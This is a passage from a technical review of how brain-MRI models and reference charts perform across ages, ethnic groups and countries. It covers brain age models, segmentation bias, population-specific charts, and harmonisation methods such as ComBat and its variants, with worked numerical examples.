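Adult-trained models that assess thyroid nodules on ultrasound had mixed results in young patients. One had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 in patients with an average age of 15.5, almost the same as in adults. Another, tested on patients up to age 21, detected about 87% of cancers, as it did in adults, but correctly cleared only 36% of harmless nodules, compared with 52% in adults. Some of the young patients it wrongly flagged could have an unnecessary needle biopsy.

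## Do models and reference charts carry over to other ethnic groups and countries?

Pyment estimated the ages of older Singaporeans about as accurately as those of older Americans, so a model does not necessarily fail in a new population. But that result covers one model, one task and one prosperous city. The evidence for other models, segmentation and reference charts is more mixed, and most of it depends on sorting people by ethnicity.

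### What an ethnicity label covers

Participants usually pick their ethnicity from a list, and the lists differ between countries. *To which reference class do you belong?* (Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues, 2024) used data from UK Biobank and the Human Connectome Project (HCP), an American study of healthy young adults. UK Biobank's Asian participants mostly have roots in South Asia, while HCP's are probably more often of East Asian descent, so a finding about Asian participants in one study may not hold in the other. Because some categories had few people, the researchers merged UK Biobank's Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese participants into one group and its African and Caribbean participants into another. They excluded people of mixed race from the analysis.

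An ethnic label does not measure anything in the body. It correlates with ancestry, and so with some genetic variants, but also with income, schooling, neighbourhood, experience of discrimination and the hospital where a person is likely to be scanned. If a model makes larger errors for one group, there are three broad explanations. Healthy anatomy may differ on average between the groups. The groups may have been scanned on different machines. Or living conditions and untreated illness, such as high blood pressure, may have changed the brains of one group more than the other's.

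The explanations overlap, because poverty and illness affect anatomy, and a thin cortex looks the same on a scan whatever the cause. But they call for different responses. Better image processing can deal with scanner differences. A model should adjust for harmless differences in anatomy so that they do not count against a patient. Adjusting for damage from deprivation, however, would hide something a doctor would want to see.

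### Brain age models

Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce compared four public brain age models and tested whether the average brain age gap, after adjusting for age, differed between ADNI's cognitively normal White, Black, Hispanic and Asian participants.

| Model | Effect of ethnicity (Cohen's f²) | p-value for ethnicity | Effect of age (Cohen's f²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIGMA | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| DeepBrainNet | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
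| Pyment | 0.06 | below 0.01 | 0.37 |
| BrainAgeNeXt | 0.04 | below 0.01 | 0.12 |

Only the two more accurate models, BrainAgeNeXt and Pyment, showed an effect, and in both it was much smaller than the effect of age. Every significant difference between two groups involved Black participants. Their gaps differed significantly from those of White, Hispanic and Asian participants with BrainAgeNeXt, but only from those of Hispanic participants with Pyment, where the difference from White participants fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

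Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce think the larger errors of ENIGMA and DeepBrainNet probably masked any effect, so the zeros for these models are not evidence that they perform better. In samples balanced across the four datasets, the brain age gap had a standard deviation of 7.4 years for DeepBrainNet and 14.8 for ENIGMA, against 4.3 for BrainAgeNeXt. A two-year difference between groups is easy to miss with that much scatter.

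Even where ethnicity had an effect, "small" can mislead, because Cohen's f² depends on how many people belong to each group. If a share p of the sample differs from everyone else by d standard deviations, then

f² = p(1 − p)d²

Black participants were 83 of the 1,123 people with a label in the full ADNI sample, or about 7%. If a group of that size differed from the rest by half a standard deviation (about two years for BrainAgeNeXt), f² would be only 0.016, below the usual threshold for a small effect. A low f² means ethnicity explains little of the variation in the whole sample, but it doesn't rule out a consistent error for a minority.

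The ADNI data cannot establish what causes the gap. The images come from at least eight types of scanner, and the researchers did not adjust for scanner type. They found no link between the gap and years of education, but most ADNI volunteers are highly educated (16 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2), so a link would have been very hard to detect. All the volunteers were over 50, so the result may not apply to younger people.

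Capó, Vitali and colleagues (2025), in *UK Biobank MRI data can power the development of generalizable brain clocks*, were more optimistic. They trained many kinds of model on UK Biobank, tested them on ADNI and another American dementia collection, and report consistent performance across ethnic groups and scanner makers. Their best models had average errors under one year on outside data, after a correction for age bias. Such corrections can lower the error without any new information from the scans, so errors that small are hard to take at face value. They can also shrink the differences between groups, so equal errors after correction are weak evidence that the original predictions were equally accurate across groups.

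### Segmentation in Black and White adults

Ethnic differences in segmentation are easier to study because an expert can outline the same structure in everyone. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues, 2025) used HCP scans of people aged 22 to 35. A neuroanatomist had outlined the left and right nucleus accumbens, a small, deep brain structure involved in reward. The researchers trained each method four times, once each on Black women, Black men, White women and White men, with 30 to 33 people in each group. They tested every version on the same 78 people, drawn in nearly equal numbers from the four groups.

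Three of the methods were neural networks: nnU-Net, CoTr and UNesT. The fourth, ANTs, is older and does not learn in the same way. It warps atlases, which are scans that an expert has outlined, to fit the new scan, then combines the warped outlines by a weighted vote. Each version of ANTs used ten atlases. The table gives average Dice scores for the right nucleus accumbens. The last column gives the estimated gain when the training group and the test subject were of the same race but not the same sex.

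| Method | Trained on White men | Trained on White women | Trained on Black men | Trained on Black women | Gain from matching race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.867 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.000 |
| CoTr | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.858 | 0.002 |
| UNesT | 0.832 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.008 |
| ANTs | 0.820 | 0.816 | 0.781 | 0.792 | 0.021 |

Matching race clearly helped ANTs and slightly helped UNesT, but matching sex alone helped none of the methods. The two most accurate methods were barely affected. Danaee and colleagues suggest that nnU-Net was protected by training heavily on altered images (rotated, rescaled, blurred or changed in contrast), which makes it harder for a network to rely on features peculiar to one group. They did not test this explanation by training without the alterations.

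In this experiment, mismatched training lowered ANTs' scores on White women but not on Black women. When ANTs used atlases from White men, it scored 0.81 on White women and 0.82 on Black women. When it used atlases from Black men, it scored 0.80 on Black women but only 0.74 on White women. This is the reverse of the usual worry about skewed data, though it may be a quirk of small atlas sets.

Volumes were a bigger problem. In the expert's outlines of the 78 test subjects, the nucleus accumbens differed significantly in size between Black and White participants. In the automated outlines, that difference was significant in only one of 32 analyses (four methods, four training groups and two sides of the brain), but the difference between men and women was still significant in 28. The automated volumes also varied less from person to person than the expert's did. A researcher who used these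 tools to compare Black and White participants would probably report no difference in volume, despite Dice scores above 0.8.

More varied training data helped UNesT but had an unclear effect on ANTs. UNesT's outlines were most accurate, and most consistent across groups, after training on 120 people, 30 from each group. For ANTs, increasing a balanced set from 10 to 40 atlases raised the average score for the right side from 0.78 to 0.81 but widened the differences between groups. Most of that widening came from White women, whose scores averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.18, several times that of any other group. One completely failed scan among the 19 White women would produce almost exactly those figures and may explain the apparent loss of fairness.

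Danaee and colleagues studied one brain structure in healthy young adults. They describe an earlier study by Ioannou and colleagues that tested another network on 78 brain structures and found bias by race and sex in only some of them. In both studies, bias by race was larger than bias by sex.

### What makes a group recognisable from a scan

Neural networks can often tell a person's recorded race from a brain scan, which radiologists can't easily do. If the clue came only from scanner settings, developers could remove it by cleaning the images. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) looked for its source. They used an existing pair of models to split each scan into two parts. One is an image that keeps the shape of the brain but suppresses differences in brightness and contrast. The other is a list of 512 numbers that summarises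 the contrast and leaves out most of the anatomy. They trained separate networks to predict whether a person was Black or White from the whole scan, the anatomy image or the contrast summary.

The scores below are balanced accuracies, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Training data | Test data | Whole scan | Anatomy only | Contrast only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | OASIS | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ADNI | ADNI | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
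| HCP | HCP | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| OASIS | HCP | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| ADNI | HCP | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| HCP | OASIS | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Anatomy carried most of the information about race, and networks that used it still worked on other datasets. The contrast summary was less informative and usually became useless on other datasets, although the network trained on HCP was a partial exception. This would be expected if contrast predicts race mainly because of local coincidences, such as which clinic recruited most of the Black volunteers.

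The split between anatomy and contrast was imperfect. A simple classifier could still pick the right scanner and protocol from the anatomy images 42.5% of the time, against 6.7% by guessing among the 15 possibilities. The network that read the contrast summary was also smaller and simpler than the one that read images, which may partly explain its lower score. ADNI had only 84 Black participants, so its figures are rough. Even so, the gap between the anatomy and contrast scores is wide and appeared in all three datasets.

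"Anatomy" here means any difference in brain shape, whether it comes from ancestry, childhood poverty or decades of high blood pressure. As Avci and colleagues stress, being able to predict race from a brain scan doesn't prove that a model treats anyone unfairly, but it does mean a model could use race as a shortcut. If most of the Black participants in a training set have dementia and most of the White ones don't, a disease classifier can raise its score by recognising race. Removing scanner differences would leave most of this risk in place, and removing every anatomical feature linked to race could delete signs of the disease.

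The same experiment included a rare direct test of whether a model trained on older people works on younger ones. Avci and colleagues trained a network to predict age on OASIS, whose participants were 42 to 97, and tested it on HCP adults under 37. Its mean absolute error was 26 years. Guessing the average OASIS age for everyone would have given a mean error of about 43 years, so some of what the network learned carried over, but far too little to be useful.

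### How a reference chart produces a centile

A reference chart turns a measurement into a centile in two steps. A statistical model first estimates, from the reference group, the typical value of a brain measure for a given age and sex and how much healthy people vary around it. It then expresses the person's distance from the typical value as a deviation score, z. In the version that Rutherford and colleagues use,

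z = (measured value − expected value) / √(σ² + σ*²)

where σ is the spread among healthy people and σ* is the model's uncertainty about its own estimate. Suppose the chart expects a cortex 2.50 mm thick in a woman of 65, with a spread of 0.10 mm and negligible uncertainty, and hers measures 2.38 mm. Her z is −1.2, which corresponds to the 12th centile if the scores follow a bell curve. If the reference group had few women of her age and σ* were 0.05 mm, her z would be about −1.07 and she would be on the 14th centile. The chart makes weaker statements where it has less data.

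That safeguard works for age and sex because the model accounts for them, but it doesn't work for ethnicity if the model has no information about it. A Black woman of 65 receives the same expected value and uncertainty as a White woman of 65, even if the reference group included no Black women.

A modest mismatch can change how many people fall outside the normal range. If a healthy group's average is δ standard deviations below the chart's, and its spread is the same, the share of that group below the chart's 5th centile is

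Φ(−1.645 + δ)

where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve below a point. For δ = 0.2 the share is 7.4%, and for δ = 0.5 it is 12.6%, two and a half times the intended rate.

Rutherford and colleagues checked for mismatches of this kind in charts of cortical thickness for 148 brain regions. One set of charts, already public, came from about 58,000 people. Their ethnic make-up is unknown because many of the contributing studies did not collect or share it. The researchers also built two sets of charts from HCP and UK Biobank data, one of which took race into account. The table shows the percentage of regions in which the deviation scores of healthy Asian or Black people differed significantly from those of White people.

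| Comparison | Public charts | New charts without race | New charts with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCP, White and Asian | 40% | 49% | 9% |
| HCP, White and Black | 55% | 51% | 5% |
| UK Biobank, White and Asian | under 19% | 25% | 19% |
| UK Biobank, White and Black | 45% | 37% | 7% |

White participants averaged close to zero on every chart. On the charts that did not include race, Asian and Black participants mostly scored below zero, meaning their cortex was thinner than the chart predicted, which a clinician might read as a sign of disease. The percentages depend on sample size as well as the size of the differences, and the public charts were tested on a different group from the new ones, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

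Adding race to the reference charts removed most of the differences in average scores, but a simple classifier could still identify a person's recorded race from their scores across all 148 regions. Its average AUC was 0.85 in HCP and 0.77 in UK Biobank, compared with 0.81 and 0.73 when the charts did not include race, so the adjustment if anything made race easier to detect.

There are two likely reasons. First, the model could only shift each region's average up or down for a group, but Rutherford and colleagues found that the spread of scores also differed between groups. Second, the shifts were estimated from very few people, because the researchers had kept most Black and Asian participants for testing. That left about 59 from each group among the 29,553 UK Biobank training scans, and about 14 Asian participants in HCP. With race in the model, the average scores of UK Biobank's Asian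 participants changed sign, which can easily happen when an adjustment is estimated from so few people.

### Chinese and Western charts

China has enough scans to build its own chart. The lifespan curves of Bethlehem and colleagues drew on 101,457 people, but fewer than 3,000 were from China, all scanned in two cities. In *Population-specific brain charts reveal Chinese-Western differences in neurodevelopmental trajectories*, Sun, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected scans of 43,037 healthy people aged 0 to 100 from 384 Chinese sites and, for comparison, scans of 56,339 people from 174 sites in eight Western countries. They fitted the same kind of curves as Bethlehem and colleagues to 296 brain measures, adjusting for each site.

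The Chinese and Western curves had the same general shape but peaked at different ages. The last column gives the peaks that Bethlehem and colleagues found for the same measures.

| Measure | Chinese peak (years) | Compared with the Western curve | Peak in Bethlehem and colleagues (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical thickness | 4.2 | 0.9–1.7 years later | 1.7 |
| Cortical surface area | 12.4 | 0.9–1.7 years later | 11.0 |
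| Volume of the whole cerebrum | 13.4 | 0.9–1.7 years later | 12.5 |
| Subcortical grey matter volume | 16.6 | 0.9–1.7 years later | 14.4 |
| White matter volume | 31.0 | 0.9–1.7 years later | 28.7 |
| Volume of the cerebellum | 15.3 | 3.6 years earlier | Not given |
| Volume inside the skull | 19.9 | 2.1 years earlier | Not given |

Some of these differences are better supported than others. If cortical thickness peaked 0.9 to 1.7 years earlier in Western populations than in the Chinese one, the Western peak would fall between 2.5 and 3.3 years, yet Bethlehem and colleagues put it at 1.7 using mostly Western data. Two teams' estimates for similar populations thus differ by about as much as the estimates for Western and Chinese populations. Sun and colleagues also used one program for children under two and another for everyone older, and the thickness peak is close to the age at which the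 program changed.

The peak in skull volume is doubtful for another reason. Adults' skulls do not shrink much, so a curve that falls after age 20 probably reflects smaller heads in older generations. Each person was scanned only once, so the curves cannot separate ageing from differences between people born in 1940 and in 2000. Living standards in China changed enormously between those dates, which may partly explain the earlier Chinese peak.

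Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways and correlated each new pattern of peak differences with the original. Resampling the data or leaving out single sites gave correlations of 0.94 or more, and randomly splitting each population in half gave 0.84. When they included only people who identified as Han Chinese or White, the correlation fell to 0.66. Sample size alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the Han group (20,104 people) was nearly as large as a random half of the Chinese sample, and the White group (44,915) was much larger than half of the Western sample. Fewer than half of the Chinese participants had a recorded ethnicity, and those who did may have come from particular sites or age groups. The general pattern held across these checks, but the exact differences for individual measures are less certain than one would infer from their narrow confidence intervals.

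To test whether a Chinese chart works better for Chinese people, the researchers set aside 1,368 healthy participants aged 6 to 95 and rebuilt the Chinese and Western charts without them. They added 1,223 other healthy people from the same hospitals to the Western data so that both charts could learn the adjustment for each hospital. The Chinese chart predicted the brain measures of the 1,368 more accurately overall. R² rose by at least 5% for 94 of the 296 measures, including 41 where it rose by at least 10%, and the gain was largest for the thickness of the areas that handle movement and touch. For the other 202 measures, the gain was under 5% or absent.

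This was a fairly strict test because the hospital adjustments would have absorbed most of the difference on the Western chart too if Chinese people's cortex were just a little thinner at every age. The Chinese chart's remaining advantage must therefore come largely from the shape of the curves and the spread around them.

The evidence on patients is harder to interpret. In 399 Chinese people with Alzheimer's disease, the Chinese chart found more extreme deviations (z beyond ±2.6) than the Western chart, a medium-sized difference (Cohen's d = 0.58). If the Chinese chart is taken as correct, the Western chart gave too few extreme scores for 82 measures and too many for 28. In schizophrenia and depression the differences were tiny (d = 0.14 and 0.06). Sun and colleagues conclude that the Chinese charts are more sensitive. But a chart with a narrower normal range gives more extreme scores to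 patients and healthy people alike, so a higher count in patients is an improvement only if the count in healthy people does not also rise.

*Multi-Racial Normative Data for Lobar and Subcortical Brain Volumes in Old Age* reports a similar result from a comparison of 1,686 healthy Koreans aged 59 to 89 with 851 White Americans from ADNI and OASIS. After adjustment for age, sex, head size and scanner type, volumes differed in every lobe and nearly every deep structure. The ventricles were an exception. Brain age networks rely heavily on them, which may help explain why Pyment did well in Singapore.

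Neither comparison can separate the effects of ancestry from those of country. The Korean and Chinese participants were scanned in their home countries and the White participants in the West, so the groups differed in diet, schooling, health care and individual scanners as well as ethnicity. People of Chinese descent who live in the West could help separate these factors, but Sun and colleagues excluded the 2.5% of their Western participants who identified as Chinese or Asian, well over a thousand people.

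### Differences within one country

Charts can also shift within one country when the mix of families changes. Researchers showed this with 1,162 American children aged 3 to 18 from the PING study, which had recruited in eight cities through advertisements and word of mouth. In 35% of the families a parent had a postgraduate degree, compared with 11% nationally, and 38% earned at least $100,000 a year, compared with 26% nationally. The researchers weighted each child's data so that the sample matched the 2010 census on race and ethnicity, sex, parental education and income, then fitted growth curves with and without the weights.

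With the weights, cortical surface area peaked at 9.7 years instead of 12.1, and total deep grey matter volume peaked at 9.4 instead of 12.1. Cortical volume peaked 0.8 years earlier. Cortical thickness fell steadily with age with or without the weights. The 2.4-year shift in peak surface area is larger than the difference between the Chinese and Western charts on that measure.

Part of the shift may come from the type of curve, because a simple arch fitted the unweighted data best, while an S-shaped curve, which can peak at a different point, fitted the weighted data best. Weighting also gives a few children from underrepresented groups a lot of influence. Ethnicity is unlikely to be the main cause, because White children made up 42% of the sample and 70% of the census figures, so the weights increased their influence. Money and education are more likely causes. The researchers point to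 evidence that children in deprived homes mature faster, although the analysis could not separate the factors. Even after weighting, the sample is not a random sample of the country's children.

*Population-level normative models reveal race- and socioeconomic-related variability in cortical thickness* (Harnett, Fani and colleagues, 2024) looked directly at social conditions in 6,505 Black and White 12-year-olds from the ABCD study, concentrating on brain regions that handle responses to threat. Black and White children differed in many of these regions, usually by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Their circumstances differed far more, with about 54% of the White children's families earning $100,000 or more, compared with 11% of the Black children's.

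The researchers then estimated how much of each brain difference they could attribute to four factors: family income, neighbourhood disadvantage, the child's own experience of discrimination, and racial prejudice in the child's state. In the regions where these factors mattered, they accounted for between 10% and about 100% of the difference, and for roughly a third in the hippocampus. The rest need not be genetic, because four coarse measurements cannot capture a whole childhood. The estimates also assume that social conditions change the brain and not the reverse, which is reasonable for 12-year-olds, who do not choose their parents' income or their state.

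Harnett and colleagues also found a problem with the usual adjustment for scanning site. The 21 sites differed sharply in income and neighbourhood disadvantage, and site almost completely determined the measure of state-level prejudice. Adjusting for site shrank the brain differences linked to race and to social conditions. Researchers make this adjustment to remove the effects of scanners, but in a segregated country it also removes some of the effects of where people live.

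### Separate charts for separate groups

The main argument for separate charts is that shared ones can misclassify people. If healthy Chinese or Korean adults differ from the Western average, a shared chart will flag too many of them as abnormal on some measures and miss early disease on others. Sun and colleagues found both kinds of error. A national chart is also simple to use, because a hospital in Wuhan can apply it to its patients without asking their ethnicity.

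Charts divided by race within a country are more contentious, since a clinic would first have to assign each patient to a group. *Bioethical and critical consciousness in clinical translational neuroscience* cites the precedent of cognitive testing, where neuropsychologists have used separate and faulty norms for different racial groups, and notes calls to remove race from normative models altogether. It also warns that models trained on White participants often fail for Black participants, so removing race from a model does not make it fair.

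The main danger of a separate chart is that it can make the effects of harm look normal. Suppose that poverty and untreated high blood pressure have lowered the average thickness of some brain region by half a standard deviation in one group. A patient from that group on the 5th centile of the general chart would be on about the 13th centile of the group's own chart, and a doctor who investigates only people below the 5th would not investigate further. The general chart would flag more people in that group whose brains show no disease. Which error is worse depends on the use. A chart meant to detect Alzheimer's disease should arguably allow for differences present since childhood, but a chart meant to show the damage done by deprivation must not.

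Small groups also face a statistical problem. A chart built for one group will miss that group's true average by about 1/√n standard deviations, where n is the number of people who inform the estimate at a given age and sex. If the group's true average differs from everyone else's by 0.2 standard deviations, a separate chart is more accurate than the shared one only when n is above 25 or so, and the outer centiles need many more people. China easily has enough people for its own chart, but the few dozen Bangladeshi participants scanned by UK Biobank, spread over four decades of age, are too few.

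Patients also belong to several groups at once, which makes it hard to choose a comparison group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A 60-year-old woman might be British, of Bangladeshi descent, a graduate and a smoker, and her centile might differ depending on which of these groups she is compared with. Ethnicity is only one possible basis for comparison, and Rutherford and colleagues doubt that any correction for race can work while there are too few scans to define the alternative group. They recommend collecting more representative samples and, in the meantime, openly reporting how well a chart performs for each group.

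No such figures are available for much of the world. The Black participants in these comparisons all lived in the United States or Britain, and the South Asian ones lived in Britain, so the results show little about people in Nigeria or Bangladesh, whose health care, diet and scanners differ. Latin America is represented by the 47 healthy Argentines in the four-model comparison. The models' average estimates for them ranged from 3.3 years too young to 1.7 years too old, and no model's estimates were significantly offset from those for Canadians of the same age. But with 47 people and one scanner, that comparison could detect only a large error.

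## Can harmonising scans from different sites repair the skew?

Harmonisation might let developers add scans of younger people, or of people in other countries, from studies that used different machines, but it cannot itself supply missing scans. To combine the data, a method has to separate the scanner's effect on a measurement from the person's, and sites usually differ in both. The most widely used method, ComBat, uses regression to do this. It works well when sites scan similar people but can fail badly when one site scans students and another scans pensioners.

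### How ComBat works

Statisticians devised ComBat to remove differences between batches of gene-activity measurements. Brain researchers have used it in more than 50 studies since 2017, by the count of Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Site effects how-to and when*. It takes a table of measurements, such as the thickness of each cortical region in each person, and treats every entry as a sum:

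measurement = feature mean + covariate effects + site shift + site scale × noise

A feature is one kind of measurement, such as the thickness of one region. Covariates are the characteristics whose effects researchers want to keep, usually age and sex. In symbols, for one person, one site and one feature:

Y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

Here α is the feature mean, X is the person's covariates, and β is the covariates' effects. The site shift γ raises or lowers every reading from a scanner, the site scale δ widens or narrows the spread of those readings around their average, and ε is the person's difference from what the covariates predict.

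ComBat begins with a regression for each feature, which estimates the mean, the covariate effects and a shift for every site. It then standardises each measurement by subtracting the value that the mean and covariates predict and dividing by the typical spread σ:

Z = (Y − α − Xβ) / σ

Suppose the regression predicts a thickness of 2.50 mm for a woman of 60, with a standard deviation of 0.10 mm, and hers measures 2.41 mm. Her Z-score is −0.9, which combines her own difference from the average with any effect of her site's scanner.

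The obvious estimate of the site's shift is the average Z of everyone scanned there, but an average of ten people is unreliable. ComBat therefore borrows information from the other features, a technique called empirical Bayes. It assumes that a site's shifts in different regions come from one bell curve, with mean γ̄ and variance τ², and pulls each region's estimate γ̂ towards that mean:

γ* = (nτ²γ̂ + δ²γ̄) / (nτ² + δ²)

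where n is the number of people at the site. Say the woman's site has an average Z of −0.8 in this region and −0.3 across all regions, with τ² = 0.04 and δ = 1. If the site scanned ten people, the estimated shift is −0.44. If it scanned 200, the estimate is −0.74, close to the site's own average for the region. ComBat estimates the site scale in a similar way and repeats the two calculations until they settle, because each depends on the other.

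The last step removes the site's part and restores the covariate effects:

harmonised Y = σ(Z − γ*) / δ* + α + Xβ

The woman's thickness becomes 2.45 mm if her site scanned ten people and 2.48 mm if it scanned 200. ComBat preserves the effects of age and sex, but only because the researchers listed them. It removes the scanner effect along with any average difference between sites that comes from an unlisted characteristic, such as schooling, income or ethnicity. This is one way the site adjustment that Harnett and colleagues examined can erase the effects of where children live.

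Harmonising makes measurements from different sites comparable, but not necessarily more accurate. ComBat requires the site shifts, weighted by the number of people at each site, to add up to zero, so it adjusts all measurements towards those of the average scanner in the collection. If UK Biobank supplies most of the scans, that average is close to UK Biobank's own scanners.

Standard ComBat assumes that people vary by the same amount at every age and that a scanner affects young and old brains equally. Bayer and colleagues also say that these assumptions fit data from a whole lifetime poorly. They advise against using standard ComBat when variation between people changes with age or when sites differ greatly in size.

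### Variants of ComBat

Standard ComBat usually models the effect of age as a straight line. ComBat-GAM, which *Harmonization of large MRI datasets for the analysis of brain imaging patterns* (2020) applied to 10,477 scans from 18 studies, uses a smooth curve instead. The curve matters most in the young, whose brain regions do not change at a steady rate with age. *A Brain Morphometry Study with Across-Site Harmonization Using a ComBat-Generalized Additive Model* used the method to produce reference volumes for children and adolescents.

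CovBat also corrects differences between scanners in how the thicknesses of different brain regions vary together. These differences can remain even when each region has the same average thickness and spread on both scanners, and a machine learning model can use them to identify the scanner. CovBat runs ComBat, finds the principal components of the remaining variation (the main patterns in which regions vary together), gives each component the same average and spread at every site, and adds the covariate effects back.

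In *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021) tested two harmonisation methods, ComBat and CovBat, on 505 ADNI participants from 64 sites. A classifier trained to identify Siemens scanners from cortical thickness had a median AUC of 0.89 on the raw data, 0.66 after ComBat and 0.46, about chance level, after CovBat. The AUC for detecting Alzheimer's disease rose slightly, from 0.74 on the raw data to 0.78 after ComBat and 0.79 after CovBat. However, in simulations with about 25 people per site and many features, CovBat could make sites easier to recognise.

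A third variant, ComBatLS, preserves the effects of covariates on the spread of measurements as well as on their average. *ComBatLS* compared the method with ComBat-GAM on 55,237 people aged 3 to 99 from 202 sites. Both removed differences between studies about equally well, and a person's centiles differed between the two methods by only 0.35 of a centile on average. But for 42.2% of people, the choice of method changed whether at least one measurement fell in the extreme 5% at either end. Many of these people were presumably close to the threshold already. A clinic that flags anyone with at least one such extreme measurement would therefore flag different people depending on the harmonisation method, which patients and doctors never see.

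All of these methods need scans from a group of people on each scanner, so a hospital with one patient and a scanner that the developers never saw cannot use them directly. Garcia-Dias, Scarpazza and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroharmony*, trained a model on 15,026 people from 62 scanners to predict ComBat's corrections from 68 measures of image quality, such as contrast and blur, and the person's age, sex and brain volumes. The model can correct a single scan if its quality falls within the range of the training data. However, some pairs of scanners in that data had almost no ages in common, and the model would learn any mistakes ComBat made there. The training data also covered only ages 18 to 70.

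### Changing the images

Image-level methods such as IGUANe alter the scan itself instead of a table of measurements, so any model that takes images as input can use the result, including networks that never produce regional volumes. Roca, Kuchcinski and colleagues (2023) used a design called CycleGAN in *A three-dimensional deep learning model for inter-site harmonization of structural MR images*. One network redraws scans from site B in the style of site A, and another redraws them back. A third network is trained to distinguish redrawn scans from real ones, which pushes the redrawn scans to look real. Scans that have been redrawn back must also closely match the originals, which discourages changes to the anatomy.

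Age differences between sites are as much of a risk here as in ComBat. If site A's volunteers are older, its real scans show larger ventricles, and a network trained to make its output pass as a site A scan may learn to enlarge a young person's ventricles. Roca and colleagues guarded against this by sampling training scans in age bands, so that at each step both sites were equally likely to supply a person of a given age. Their six sites had mean ages from 30 to 70. This sampling was possible because the reference site had scanned people from 20 to 86 and so shared ages with every other site. After harmonisation, the sites' images were more alike and the link between age and grey matter volume was stronger. A neuroradiologist who rated 120 scans without knowing which had been altered found that signs of ageing, such as enlarged ventricles, were preserved.

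Applying ComBat voxel by voxel is a cruder alternative. Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, found that networks could name the manufacturer of a scanner with over 98% accuracy in three datasets and 93–96% in a fourth, although the researchers had already evened out the brightness of the images. Disease classifiers trained on one manufacturer's scans did much worse on another's, and ComBat brought no noticeable improvement. (A different approach, training on artificial scans with random contrast, avoids the need to harmonise at all.)

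### When two sites share no ages

An example with invented but realistic numbers shows why age overlap matters so much. Site A scans people of about 25 and finds a mean cortical thickness of 2.70 mm. Site B scans people of about 70 on another machine and finds 2.43 mm. The difference is 0.27 mm, and the ages are 45 years apart. If the cortex thins by r millimetres a year, then

scanner effect = 0.27 − 45r

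| Assumed thinning (mm a year) | Gap due to age (mm) | Gap due to scanner (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.006 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.008 | 0.36 | −0.09 (site B's machine reads too thick) |

Every row fits the two averages exactly. Scanner effects of this size are plausible, since Kushol and colleagues cite a difference of 0.15 mm when a study changed from a General Electric to a Siemens machine. If everyone at site A were exactly 25 and everyone at site B exactly 70, ComBat's regression would have no unique solution with age as a covariate. Without age, ComBat would assign the whole 0.27 mm to the scanner and make the 70-year-olds' cortex appear as thick as the students'.

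Choosing the wrong row damages any brain age model trained on the result. Suppose the cortex really thins by 0.004 mm a year and the scanner accounts for 0.09 mm, but the researchers assume no scanner effect. A model trained on the uncorrected thickness learns a thinning rate of 0.006 mm a year. It estimates an age of 40 for a healthy 25-year-old who measures 2.61 mm at site B. Now suppose there is no scanner effect, but the researchers add a 0.09 mm correction anyway. The model learns a rate of 0.004 mm a year and estimates an age of about 92 for a healthy 70-year-old scanned on a machine that matches site A's.

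Age differences within each site can help separate the effect of age from the effect of the scanner. If 28-year-olds at site A have thinner cortex than 22-year-olds, and 73-year-olds at site B have thinner cortex than 67-year-olds, the regression can estimate the yearly rate of thinning from these comparisons, which the scanner does not affect. But it must then apply that rate across the 45-year age gap between the sites, so a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the scanner effect. With N people in total, an age spread of w years within each site and a spread of 0.10 mm in thickness among people of the same age, the standard error of the scanner effect is roughly 45 × 0.10 / (w√N) mm.

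| People in total | Age spread within each site (years) | Uncertainty of the scanner effect (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 5,600 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.02 |

With 200 people and narrow age ranges, the data are not enough to distinguish a scanner effect of 0.09 mm from no effect. Widening the age range at each site helps as much as recruiting eleven times as many people.

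This calculation assumes that the cortex thins at the same rate throughout. Suppose site A covers ages 20 to 30, site B covers 65 to 75, and both show thinning of 0.004 mm a year. A straight line then attributes 0.09 mm of the gap between the sites to the scanner. But neither site scanned anyone between 30 and 65, and if the cortex thinned by about 0.0066 mm a year in those decades, age would explain the whole gap. ComBat-GAM can fit either course, but it penalises bending and so favours the straighter one. In this case, that penalty determines the older group's corrected cortical thickness. Scanning more volunteers of the same ages would not change that.

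The same problem is worse when each country has its own scanner. If healthy 40-year-olds average 2.60 mm on one country's machine and 2.55 mm on another's, the difference may lie in the people, the machines or both. Everyone scanned at a given site is from the same country, so there is no within-site slope to separate these effects, and more scans from the same sites would not reduce the uncertainty. ComBat removes the difference if the researchers do not list country as a covariate, and if they do, the regression again has no unique solution. Combining J-ADNI or BrainLat with American data creates this problem. A hospital that scans people from both populations on one machine provides the missing comparison, although emigrants may differ from those who stayed.

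### The study that did best without harmonisation

The largest direct comparison of site corrections for brain age favoured making no correction. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-age prediction*, pooled FreeSurfer measurements from 35,683 healthy people aged 5 to 90 in Australia, East Asia, Europe and North America. They used 150 measurements from each scan, covering the thickness and surface area of 68 cortical regions and the volumes of 14 deeper structures. They trained separate models for men and women with support vector regression, a method that can fit curved relationships and limits the influence of outliers.

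They tried seven ways of handling site:

- ComBat-GAM
- CovBat, with age protected as a covariate
- CovBat, without protecting age
- a method that matches subsamples of each site to the largest site
- a neural network that tries to encode brain measurements without site information
- a linear regression that subtracts site effects
- no harmonisation

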